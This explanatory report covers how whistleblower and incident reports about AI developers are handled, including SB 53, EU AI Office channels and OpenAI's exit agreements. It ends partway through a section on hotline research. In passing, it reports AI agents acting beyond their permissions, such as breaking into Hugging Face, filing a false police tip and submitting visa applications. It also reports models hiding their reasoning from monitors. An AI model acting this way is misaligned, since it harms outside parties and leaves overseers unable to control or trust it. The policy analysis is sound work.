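# Handling whistleblower and incident reports about AI developers when the developer holds the evidence

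## What a report about an AI developer is, and where the proof lies

In a report about an AI developer, someone claims that a company that builds AI systems did something wrong, or that one of its systems caused or nearly caused harm. The person who makes the claim, called the reporter, may be an employee, a contractor, a customer, a user or an outside researcher. The body or procedure that receives the claim, called the channel, may be a company hotline, a board committee or a regulator's online form.

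Accused companies in any industry hold much of the evidence against them. AI developers hold an unusually large share because the dispute is often about software that runs only on machines they control, and the results of their safety tests stay in their own systems. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that often the only people who know enough to identify a model's risks are those who helped build it. A reporting channel can therefore receive a serious, detailed claim with no supporting evidence, while the company could prove or refute it from its own files.

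### Three kinds of report

An insider's allegation of misconduct comes from someone who works or used to work at the developer, who might say, for example, that staff rushed a test or managers ignored a warning. Insiders can often name the document, the meeting and the day without being able to prove any of it. In November 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, more than two dozen sources told the news site Axios that some of the companies' unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or had given misleading explanations to human monitors. A regulator who heard the same claims could not check them any better than a newspaper reader could, because nobody outside a company can run a model it has not released.

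Outsiders complain instead about how a system behaved. They have seen an effect and must guess at the cause. Four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in California that same month over what they describe as autonomous cyberattacks by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own). In Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the groups allege, among other things, that one agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and another got into an Australian government health database. They cite news coverage for both allegations, which are so far unproven, and do not have the agents' logs.

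Outsiders have better access to evidence when the system has touched their own computers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed its part only after Hugging Face had announced the breach, according to the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, Turner and Scorah, 2026).

A developer may also report its own incident to a regulator, the people affected or the public. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to tell the state about certain serious events. OpenAI said in the autumn of 2026 that it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised access tied to its systems, though a notice did not always mean that anyone had reached confidential information (Geo News, *OpenAI firings*, 2026). People usually accept that the incident in such a report happened but doubt that the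 company has disclosed all of it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer, et al., 2025) treats whistleblower protection and adverse event reporting as separate policy tools. It recommends the first as a way to learn more than developers choose to disclose, and the second as a way to track a system's effects after release. In practice, the two kinds of report overlap. An employee may allege that her company's incident report left out the worst part, and the same logs are then relevant to both her allegation and the incident.

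### The records that would settle the matter

| Record | What it can establish | What an outsider may have |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and agent logs | What a user or another computer sent to the system, and what the system did in return | The user's own copy of a chat; the server logs of a site that an agent entered |
| Training and evaluation logs | Which tests ran, when, on which version, with what result | Results of tests that an outside evaluator ran itself |
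| Model versions | Whether the behaviour happens again under the same conditions | Access to the released version, while the developer offers it |
| Internal messages and drafts | Who knew what, and when | Whatever a recipient remembers |
| Access records | Who opened, changed or copied a file | Usually nothing |

How long each kind of evidence lasts depends mainly on the developer's own settings, which a reporter seldom knows, unless a law or court order overrides them. Promises of privacy to users give developers a reason to delete conversations early. Intermediate versions of a large model need a lot of storage, and a team may have no reason to keep them once the final version works. A published table of results can easily remain available after the data from the run that produced it is gone. Outsiders can also lose access to a version that the developer still has. For example, the programmer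 Simon Willison noted the "surprise deprecation" of OpenAI's GPT-4o for ChatGPT's consumers in August 2025.

Employees see more, but three things keep them from taking copies. The most familiar is the confidentiality agreement. The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains why these agreements work even when they are legally weak. A court might well refuse to enforce one against a genuine whistleblower, but an employee cannot count on that, and the threat of a lawsuit is enough to keep most people quiet.

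Trade-secret law adds to the restrictions in the contract. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Much of what a frontier developer knows about its models qualifies. The company can sue an employee who wrongfully discloses such information, and a prosecutor can bring charges. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Much of what worries AI safety staff may not violate any law, so the immunity may not cover disclosures about it.

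These rules have a legitimate purpose. The Institute for Law & AI notes that if the law protected every disclosure about a frontier model, a company could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) by hiring one of its engineers. Publishing the details of a dangerous capability could also help someone reproduce it.

The last barrier is technical. A developer that fears theft will let staff view documents but not export them, and will record who opened each one. These precautions are sensible, but they also make an employee traceable if she copies a file to support her report.

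### OpenAI's exit agreements and what came after

The problem became public in May 2024, when the news site Vox reported on OpenAI's exit paperwork. In the passage that Willison reproduces, Vox's reporter describes an agreement that barred former employees from ever criticising the company or admitting that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity (company shares they had already earned). Departing staff had 60 days to sign a general release, but in two cases that Vox examined in a second article, the paperwork expired after seven days. An OpenAI executive acknowledged that the equity provision dated from 2019.

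Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that spring, refused to sign away his right to criticise the company. The equity he stood to lose made up 85% of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI Exodus*; *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts it at nearly $2 million. His refusal gave him no right to disclose OpenAI's records, because his confidentiality agreement still applied.

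OpenAI reversed its position within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the equity provision, although Vox then published company documents with similar terms and his signature. A memo to former staff promised that OpenAI would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company also said it would release former employees from non-disparagement obligations that were not mutual, according to a CNBC report carried by NBC Los Angeles. This covered most but not all former employees, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

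On 4 June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and risks, and that confidentiality agreements let staff raise concerns only with the companies that might be at fault. They asked developers to stop enforcing bans on criticism, to support a culture in which staff could raise concerns openly, and to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked companies not to punish people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. In return, they accepted that once an adequate anonymous route existed, staff should try it before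 going public.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, has a rule against agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. "One or more anonymous and confidential" whistleblowers then complained to the SEC in a letter of 1 July, asking it to enforce that rule against OpenAI (ABC News, *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*). Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman about the matter a month later. He cited the complaint and press reports in which OpenAI employees said that the company had "squeezed" its safety testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date.

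Former employees had copies of the exit papers because OpenAI had sent them to sign, and once Vox published the papers, there was little left to dispute. For the claim about hurried tests, the public had only what employees recalled. OpenAI held the records that could have confirmed or refuted those recollections. Grassley did not request these records in any of the three numbered questions in his letter, which covered the agreements, employees' requests to disclose information to federal authorities, and SEC investigations.

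The main change afterwards was in the freedom to criticise. Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's promise left the law as it was and that any developer could still propose equally broad terms. California has since protected some safety disclosures through SB 53. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would make contractual waivers of its protections unenforceable. Grassley introduced it in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

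Developers still largely control the evidence. At the start of October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over allegations that they had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). The three deny that they went beyond their jobs. Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers and takes the researchers' side, adds that Korbak had been a contact for one of the evaluators looking into the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI said that its investigation had found a breach of trust that went further than the researchers' public letter disclosed, and that it generally keeps employment matters private, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'*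 (2026). Privacy is an ordinary reason for an employer to give, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell who is right, even though OpenAI has messages and access records that could probably settle much of the dispute.

### From intake to decision

A channel handles a report in four stages. At intake, it records the claim, asks the reporter what she saw and how she came to see it, and finds out whether any evidence is about to disappear. At screening, it decides whether the report is within its remit, how urgent it is, and whether there is enough to justify an inquiry. During fact-finding, it requests records, interviews people and, where it can, repeats tests. At the decision stage, it concludes what happened and whether that broke a rule or created an unacceptable risk, then decides what should follow.

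If the channel waits until screening is over and fact-finding begins to ask the developer to preserve records, automatic deletion will have continued throughout the screening. A request to preserve records is much less burdensome than a request to disclose them, so the channel can send it earlier.

The intake threshold is what a report must show during screening before the channel opens an inquiry. The finding threshold is how strong the evidence must be before the channel concludes that the report is true; one possibility is "more likely than not", the usual standard in civil courts. The thresholds differ because opening an inquiry takes staff time and causes some disruption, while upholding a report can stop a product launch or end a person's career. The inquiry exists to collect the evidence that would satisfy the finding threshold, so a channel that demanded it at intake would turn away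 most reporters who had not taken files with them.

Whistleblower statutes contain another standard, which is easy to confuse with these two. Illinois protects employees who disclose a danger in the "good faith belief" that it exists, and the pending federal bill would require a reasonable belief, meaning one that a person with the reporter's knowledge could sensibly hold. This standard determines whether the employer may punish the reporter, who can meet it and still be mistaken.

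"Not proven" and "false" are different conclusions. Let p be the probability that a report is true before anyone investigates, and s the probability that a search would find proof if the report were true. Assume that a search never finds proof of a false report. If the search finds nothing, the probability that the report is true becomes p(1 − s)/(1 − ps). As an invented example, let p be 40%. If a channel has full access and a 90% chance of finding proof of a true report, finding nothing lowers the probability that the report is true to about 6%. If the channel sees only what the developer chooses to show and has a 10% chance of finding proof, the probability falls only to 37.5%. Using "unsubstantiated" in the closing letter for both cases hides this difference. To call a report false, a channel needs either a search that would very probably have found proof if the report were true, or positive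 evidence that it is false.

### The evaluator and the dashboard

In a hypothetical case, a developer releases a model and publishes the results of its dangerous-capability tests, which measure, for instance, how much the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The results look reassuring, but an evaluator on the company's staff reports that they came from an earlier version of the model. She saw on an internal dashboard that the version listed beside the scores was not the one the company released, but she didn't keep a copy.

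She may be right. She may also have read the dashboard correctly and missed a later run on the final version, from which the published figures came. Or the figures did come from the earlier version, but the two hardly differ, or the company said as much in a footnote. The developer holds what it would take to tell these apart:

- the evaluation logs, with the date of each run and an identifier for the version tested;
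- the register that links each identifier to the model released under the public name;
- the data behind the dashboard, and the history of changes to it;
- both versions of the model, if it kept the earlier one;
- the training logs for the period between them;
- drafts of the published results, and the messages of the people who prepared them;
- the access records, which would show whether she opened the dashboard when she says she did.

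An engineer with access to the evaluation logs and the register could probably compare them in an afternoon and, if they are complete, establish where the numbers came from. To find out whether anyone meant to mislead, a channel also needs the drafts and messages. To find out whether the released model is more dangerous than the published results suggest, someone has to run the tests again on both versions. Even if the evaluator is right on every point, it may still be arguable whether the company broke a rule. Bullock and Arnold imagine a developer that misrepresents its safety tests in public, and they conclude that it would be highly uncertain whether its conduct was illegal.

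## Where reports can be made now, and what each channel must do with them

The evaluator in that example can take her claim to different places depending on where she works, what her job is and which rule she thinks the company broke. California and the European Union already run channels that accept reports about AI developers. The US federal government told developers in October 2026 to report their incidents, but it was still designing the system to receive them. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

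### California's emergency office

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), incident reports go to the governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which coordinates the state's response to disasters. The law requires reports from "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Outsiders can only estimate how much computing a model used. In January 2026, the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. The list is probably longer now.

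These companies must report any "critical safety incident", a term that covers four events:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a "catastrophic risk" turns into actual harm. The term means a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, because a model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped control;
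- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The duty to report therefore arises only after someone is harmed, unless a model has deceived its developer. Evidence of deception would normally be in the developer's own monitoring logs, which nobody else would see.

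Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the developer discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. It may amend its first report when it learns more, but does not have to. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million risks a penalty of up to $1 million for each failure to report, but SB 53 sets no such penalty for smaller frontier developers.

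Because the 15 days run from discovery, a company can be slow to check its logs and still meet the deadline. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports, for example, that the false tip to the Philadelphia police came from an Anthropic model in July 2026, but that Anthropic detected it only in late September and told the police in early October. The police complained of a delay of about two months. SB 53 almost certainly did not cover the tip, but if it had, Anthropic could have easily met the deadline.

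Members of the public can use the same portal, and their reports are confidential, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The form must ask for the date, a short description, whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, and the reasons it counts as a critical safety incident. Outsiders will often struggle to give those reasons. For example, a user who has watched an AI agent behave strangely can describe what it did, but can hardly show that it was deceiving its developer.

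Cal OES "shall review" reports from developers and "may review" reports from the public. The difference presumably reflects workload, since a public form about AI is likely to attract many complaints unrelated to catastrophe. But it also lets the office set aside a report from the one person who noticed an incident that the developer missed or kept quiet about. Even for developers' reports, SB 53 does not say what a review involves or how long it may take. The office may forward a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after weighing the risks to trade secrets and security. It has no duty to tell people what happened to their reports.

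The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of these definitions. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. That fits the law's text, since nothing suggests that the attack injured anyone and the damage was presumably far below a billion dollars. If Hugging Face had filed its own report, it would probably have counted as a member of the public, and Cal OES could have declined to review the report.

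OpenAI has since said that the law is too weak. In August, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company asked for an amendment that would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the think tank GovAI, goes further and recommends mandatory reporting of near misses, which would at least cover events where only luck kept people from being hurt.

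### California's Attorney General

Many safety concerns involve no incident. For these, SB 53 protects "covered employees", the people at a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53's rules for developers.

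SB 53 sets no threshold that a report must meet before the Attorney General can act on it. The Attorney General can open an inquiry on less than reasonable cause, and can ignore a report that easily meets that standard.

It is unclear how many employees count as covered. LawAI thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety probably do, but a court could limit the term to a small team. The employment part of the California law also defines "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly, so the theft of model weights qualifies even if it causes only a loss of property. An engineer who guards the weights may therefore be free to report a danger to the Attorney General, although her employer would not have to tell Cal OES about a theft that caused no other harm.

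California's general whistleblower statute protects other employees who report a violation of the law, including SB 53, to any government agency. It does not protect them if they report a danger that involves no violation. LawAI points out that contractors have neither protection, although developers often hire them to test models.

Covered employees may use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline. According to LawAI, the office refers calls to the appropriate authority "for review and possible investigation", so a different agency may end up with the report. SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate, or to reply by any date, but a large developer must send monthly updates to an employee who reports through its internal channel.

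LawAI also objects that the state's channels are not required to offer anonymity or confidentiality. SB 53 does exempt employees' reports from public-records requests, and the Attorney General's annual summaries must not compromise an employee's confidentiality. Neither rule helps a reporter who does not want to give the state her name.

Even a prompt and careful review may not lead to action. As LawAI reads the law, Cal OES has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken a law. LawAI adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks.

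If the company published an old model's test results as the new one's, the evaluator may be reporting a violation of SB 53, which prohibits a frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The company has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. If a footnote disclosed that the results came from the old model, there may be no violation. The evaluator could still believe that the released model is dangerous, and the law would protect her for reporting a sufficiently grave danger, but the Attorney General might have no clear basis for acting on her report.

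The Attorney General can sometimes fall back on older and broader laws. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although SB 53 had not required OpenAI to report it to the state office that receives incident reports under that law. He relied on public-nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

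Bonta had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. According to his complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, of which it had publicly disclosed only 27. No court has tested these figures, and the undisclosed incidents may have been less serious. OpenAI replied that it had been open about the problem and was being singled out for something every major AI lab had found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

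Bonta's office has invited anyone with relevant information to come forward and says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Contractors, customers and outside researchers can respond, as well as covered employees, but the invitation applies to only one case against one company.

### The European Union's three forms

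The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and for general-purpose AI models, the broadly capable models on which other companies build products. Articles 53 to 55 contain the main obligations for these models, including technical documentation and, for the most advanced models, risk evaluations and the reporting of serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives reports through three forms and may be unable to take a case submitted on the wrong one.

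The whistleblower tool, which opened in November 2025, is for people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the AI Office oversees. Employees, contractors, shareholders and board members all qualify (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). People outside the EU, such as an employee in California, can also use the tool, but without EU protection from retaliation (AIWI, *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced*, 2025). AIWI, which helps whistleblowers at AI companies find lawyers, advised the AI Office on the channel's policies.

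AIWI tells insiders that they do not need definite proof, and that the office can assess a concern even if it turns out not to involve a violation. Reporters may stay anonymous throughout, using a secure European Commission inbox to receive updates, send documents and answer follow-up questions.

Those questions could matter a lot when the developer holds the evidence. An anonymous evaluator who has no copy of the dashboard can still tell an investigator what the system is called, which team runs it and roughly when she looked. The company will find it much harder to deflect a request for that particular record than a general request for its test results.

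The AI Office also commits to deadlines, unlike California's offices. According to Pingen, a reporter receives an acknowledgement within seven working days and learns within fourteen working days whether the office has the authority to handle the case. Feedback on what the office has done follows within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances, though the office may still be investigating at that point. If the office decides that a case is outside its remit, AIWI says, it will refer the matter to a national channel.

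Fourteen working days is nearly three weeks, a long time for automatic deletion to continue if the office has not yet asked the developer to preserve its records.

According to AIWI, only three staff members receive the reports, and the office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI welcomed these promises but said it could not verify them in practice, and that the office had yet to prove that it could enforce the rules.

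When the tool opened, EU law did not automatically protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Pingen wrote in January 2026 that, according to the Commission, the EU Whistleblower Directive would cover such reports from 2 August 2026. On that timetable, the protection now applies to reporters who had reasonable grounds to believe their reports were true. It should make insiders more willing to answer questions that could reveal who they are.

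The complaints tool is open to any individual or organisation, but it covers much less. Complaints must concern AI systems for which the AI Office alone is responsible, and they cannot be about alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission requires complainants to identify themselves, name the country where the incident happened and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They receive a reference number, and the AI Office tells them if the complaint is outside its remit. The office may pass a complaint to a national authority if it considers this appropriate and the complainant agrees. The Commission's description of the tool includes no deadline for a decision.

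Businesses that build on someone else's model, called "downstream providers", have a separate form for complaining under Article 89(2) that the model's developer has breached Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the form. Complainants must sign it, explain why they qualify, give reasons for the complaint and include enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged infringement. Supporting documents are welcome "where possible". The Commission promises to examine the information confidentially and to say if a complaint is ineligible, but again it has published no deadline.

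The Article 89(2) form requires more from a reporter than either of the others, although the businesses that use it may know very little about how the developer works. A company that rents access to a model sees the model's answers and whatever documentation the developer supplies. It could easily show that documentation is missing, but would have much more trouble showing that the developer skipped a safety evaluation.

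None of the three forms suits an independent researcher or an ordinary user who believes that a general-purpose model's developer has hidden a serious incident. The whistleblower tool requires a professional connection, the complaints tool excludes the relevant articles, and Article 89(2) is for downstream providers. They can still write to the AI Office, but the commitments that come with the whistleblower tool would not apply.

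Developers themselves must report serious incidents under the Act. The Hugging Face attack fell below California's threshold, but OpenAI notified EU authorities of it, according to GovAI. GovAI criticizes the European rules because they do not require an independent investigation after a report, or require developers to share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

### The federal government's demand

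In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The model was supposed to use a practice form, which had failed to load. The department processed none of the applications.

The White House responded through its Super Intelligence Force, a task force that President Trump had set up on 4 October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the task force said in a statement that companies must notify the government of such incidents and repair the harm, and called this a critical national security duty. The statement gave no penalty for a company that reports late or fails to act. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* adds that it was unclear how the government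 would check compliance.

The statement's legal force is doubtful, although it is worded as a rule. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that members did not discuss any new laws or rules at the task force's first formal meeting, on 15 October. Two days later, according to MeriTalk, Clayton cited the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. The task force would have little reason to consider this if the law already required reporting.

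The task force adopted its charter at that meeting, which began a 120-day review that would end in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and other problems. Officials have described it as a channel for developers and have not said whether it will accept reports from employees, victims or the public, so for now it depends on companies to notice and report their own incidents.

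A day after the meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. Hoefer explains that the guidance covers any "control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions nobody told it to take and compromises the controls its operator set. It defines near misses separately, and there are channels for sharing information about both with the three agencies. The guidance also recommends that developers preserve evidence and keep tamper-resistant logs.

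These definitions would probably cover the Hugging Face attack and the visa applications, since a control incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. California imposes a legal duty to report, but its definition is narrower than the federal agencies', which carries no such duty. Hoefer also says companies have a reason to hold back, because a candid report that shows what engineers knew, and when, is useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. California sued OpenAI two weeks after his article appeared, and the complaint cited the company's admissions to investigators.

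### Bills in Congress and New York's law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in November. According to Legal 500, it would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a security vulnerability, a breach of federal law on AI, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. Its protection is broader than SB 53's, particularly for contractors. Legal 500 describes protection from retaliation but no new office to receive or investigate reports, so the bill would make reporting safer without settling what happens to a report afterwards.

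The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January, and a sponsor would then have to reintroduce it. Democrats will have majorities in both chambers from January (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting could attract supermajorities, though he is less sure of these than of measures such as export controls.

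Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, could remove some of the existing state channels. It would require developers of the most capable models to report safety incidents, and its sponsors want it to replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One section would bar states from imposing their own incident-reporting duties. But according to a summary that one of the sponsors issued on 19 November, more protective state laws would stand (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*), so the effect on SB 53 is uncertain.

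California's SB 53 already lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer could then meet California's reporting requirements by following the federal standard, even if that meant sending nothing to the state.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state, compared with 15 days in California. New York still depends on the developer to recognise the incident. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues for independent reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer may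 have logs of such an attack, so there may be nobody to file a report.

### Published counts

No one appears to have published how many reports any of these channels has received or closed. Cal OES's page about the portal has no figures, and neither do the Commission's pages about its three forms. Without published counts, outsiders cannot tell how often Cal OES uses its freedom to leave a public report unreviewed, or how often the AI Office meets its deadlines.

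California will probably publish the first figures. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES and the Attorney General must each give the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. Neither appears to have announced a publication date. The summaries need only cover incidents and employee reports that the offices have reviewed, so they may omit a public report that Cal OES set aside.

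| Channel | Who may report | What a report must show | Anonymity | Deadlines | What the receiving body must do | What it may decline to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES, developers' reports | Frontier developers, who must report | A critical safety incident | Not applicable | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if death or serious injury is imminent | Review the report | Forward it; investigate further |
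| Cal OES, public reports | Anyone | The date, a description and why the incident qualifies | Confidential; no guarantee of anonymity | None | Provide the portal | Review the report; reply |
| California Attorney General | Covered employees; other employees for violations of law | No set intake threshold; reasonable cause for legal protection | No guarantee | None | Refer hotline calls to the appropriate authority | Investigate; reply |
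| EU whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the provider | A suspected violation; no definite proof | Yes | Acknowledgement in 7 working days; decision on competence in 14; feedback in 3 months, exceptionally 6 | Assess competence, keep the reporter's identity confidential, give feedback | Handle cases outside its remit |
| EU complaints tool | Any person or organisation | A detailed account of an infringement by an AI system's provider or deployer | No | None published | Treat the complaint confidentially; say if it is outside the remit | Handle complaints about general-purpose models; refer a complaint elsewhere |
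| EU Article 89(2) form | Downstream providers | A reasoned complaint with enough information to assess | No | None published | Examine the information; say if the complaint is ineligible | Handle complaints from anyone else |
| US Super Intelligence Force | Developers | An incident involving their models | Not applicable | "Immediate" disclosure | Nothing specified yet | Nothing specified yet |

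## The case for letting the developer investigate first

Almost every channel described so far eventually requires asking the accused developer for information. Many companies and their lawyers conclude from this that the developer should investigate first and that outsiders should step in only if it investigates badly.

Much of the argument is about speed. An engineer at the company can open the logs on the day a report arrives. She already knows how the company labels its models and which colleague ran the test, while an outside investigator might need weeks to learn this. She can also recognise an honest misunderstanding. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, notes that employees may have valid concerns but lack broader context about the company's priorities.

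The developer can also stop the harm. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports that in October 2026 the company cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. A regulator would have had to persuade or order the company to take either step.

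An internal inquiry can also keep confidential material, including customers' conversations and the company's own research, inside the company. Each copy of a log that leaves the company is another copy that could be stolen.

People who report problems often raise them with their employer first. About three-quarters of the people who have received awards from the SEC's whistleblower programme had first tried to raise the matter at work. But this is weak evidence that internal channels work, since these people went on to the SEC anyway.

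Companies also have some selfish reasons to investigate properly. Debevoise describes a Justice Department programme under which a company that reports its own misconduct promptly, and within 120 days of an internal complaint, can earn a presumption that prosecutors will not charge it. The firm therefore tells its clients to move fast, include people with AI expertise, and take even vague or inflammatory complaints seriously because one of the claims may be sound. But prosecutors deal with crimes, so a company has much less to fear from being slow to handle a report about a danger that breaks no law.

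### How internal channels work

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to run a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief in the danger or violation she reports, whereas she needs reasonable cause to be protected when she goes to the Attorney General, which is a higher standard. The company must update her monthly on the state of its investigation and what it has done. If she reported anonymously, it needs something like the anonymous inbox that the EU's AI Office uses to send her those updates.

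The company must also share reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This makes it harder for a middle manager to suppress a complaint, but a quarterly update could come too late if the complaint concerns a model due for release next week.

If the employee accuses an officer or director, the company does not have to share the report with that person. But California's SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company to share it anyway, and does not specify who should investigate. Under SB 53, a lawyer who answers to the accused chief executive could run the inquiry. The exception may not help if the employee knows that somebody senior changed the test results but doesn't know who.

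Some company policies go further. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a way to report that officer's own conduct to board members. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, directs employees who suspect a breach to the company's Raising Concerns Policy and promises to track and investigate their reports. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 says that employees have whistleblower protections if they report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies, but this tells them little about how the company handles internal complaints.

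OpenAI was unusual in having published its whistleblowing policy, which it did after the row over its exit agreements. When AIWI launched its "Publish Your Policies" campaign in July 2025, five of the six frontier companies it looked at had not published theirs. The campaign asked companies to publish their policies first and then to report on how well their whistleblowing systems worked, including outcomes. None of the major developers was reporting this.

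One insider told AIWI that it felt uncomfortable even to ask about whistleblowing procedures. An employee who requests the policy hints that she is thinking of using it. If the company publishes the policy on its website, she can read it at home and show it to a lawyer without having to ask for it.

The second demand would better test the case for internal inquiries, because only results can show whether a company that promises an impartial investigation ever upholds a complaint that is expensive to accept. SB 53 has since made an internal process compulsory for large developers, but it does not require them to publish the process or its results.

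### A study of hotline records

The best-known evidence that internal channels help comes from other industries. For *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records of more than a million internal reports by employees of publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX, which runs hotlines for other firms. Stubben and Welch measured how heavily each company's staff used the hotline, allowed for differences such as size, and looked at the company's later legal troubles.

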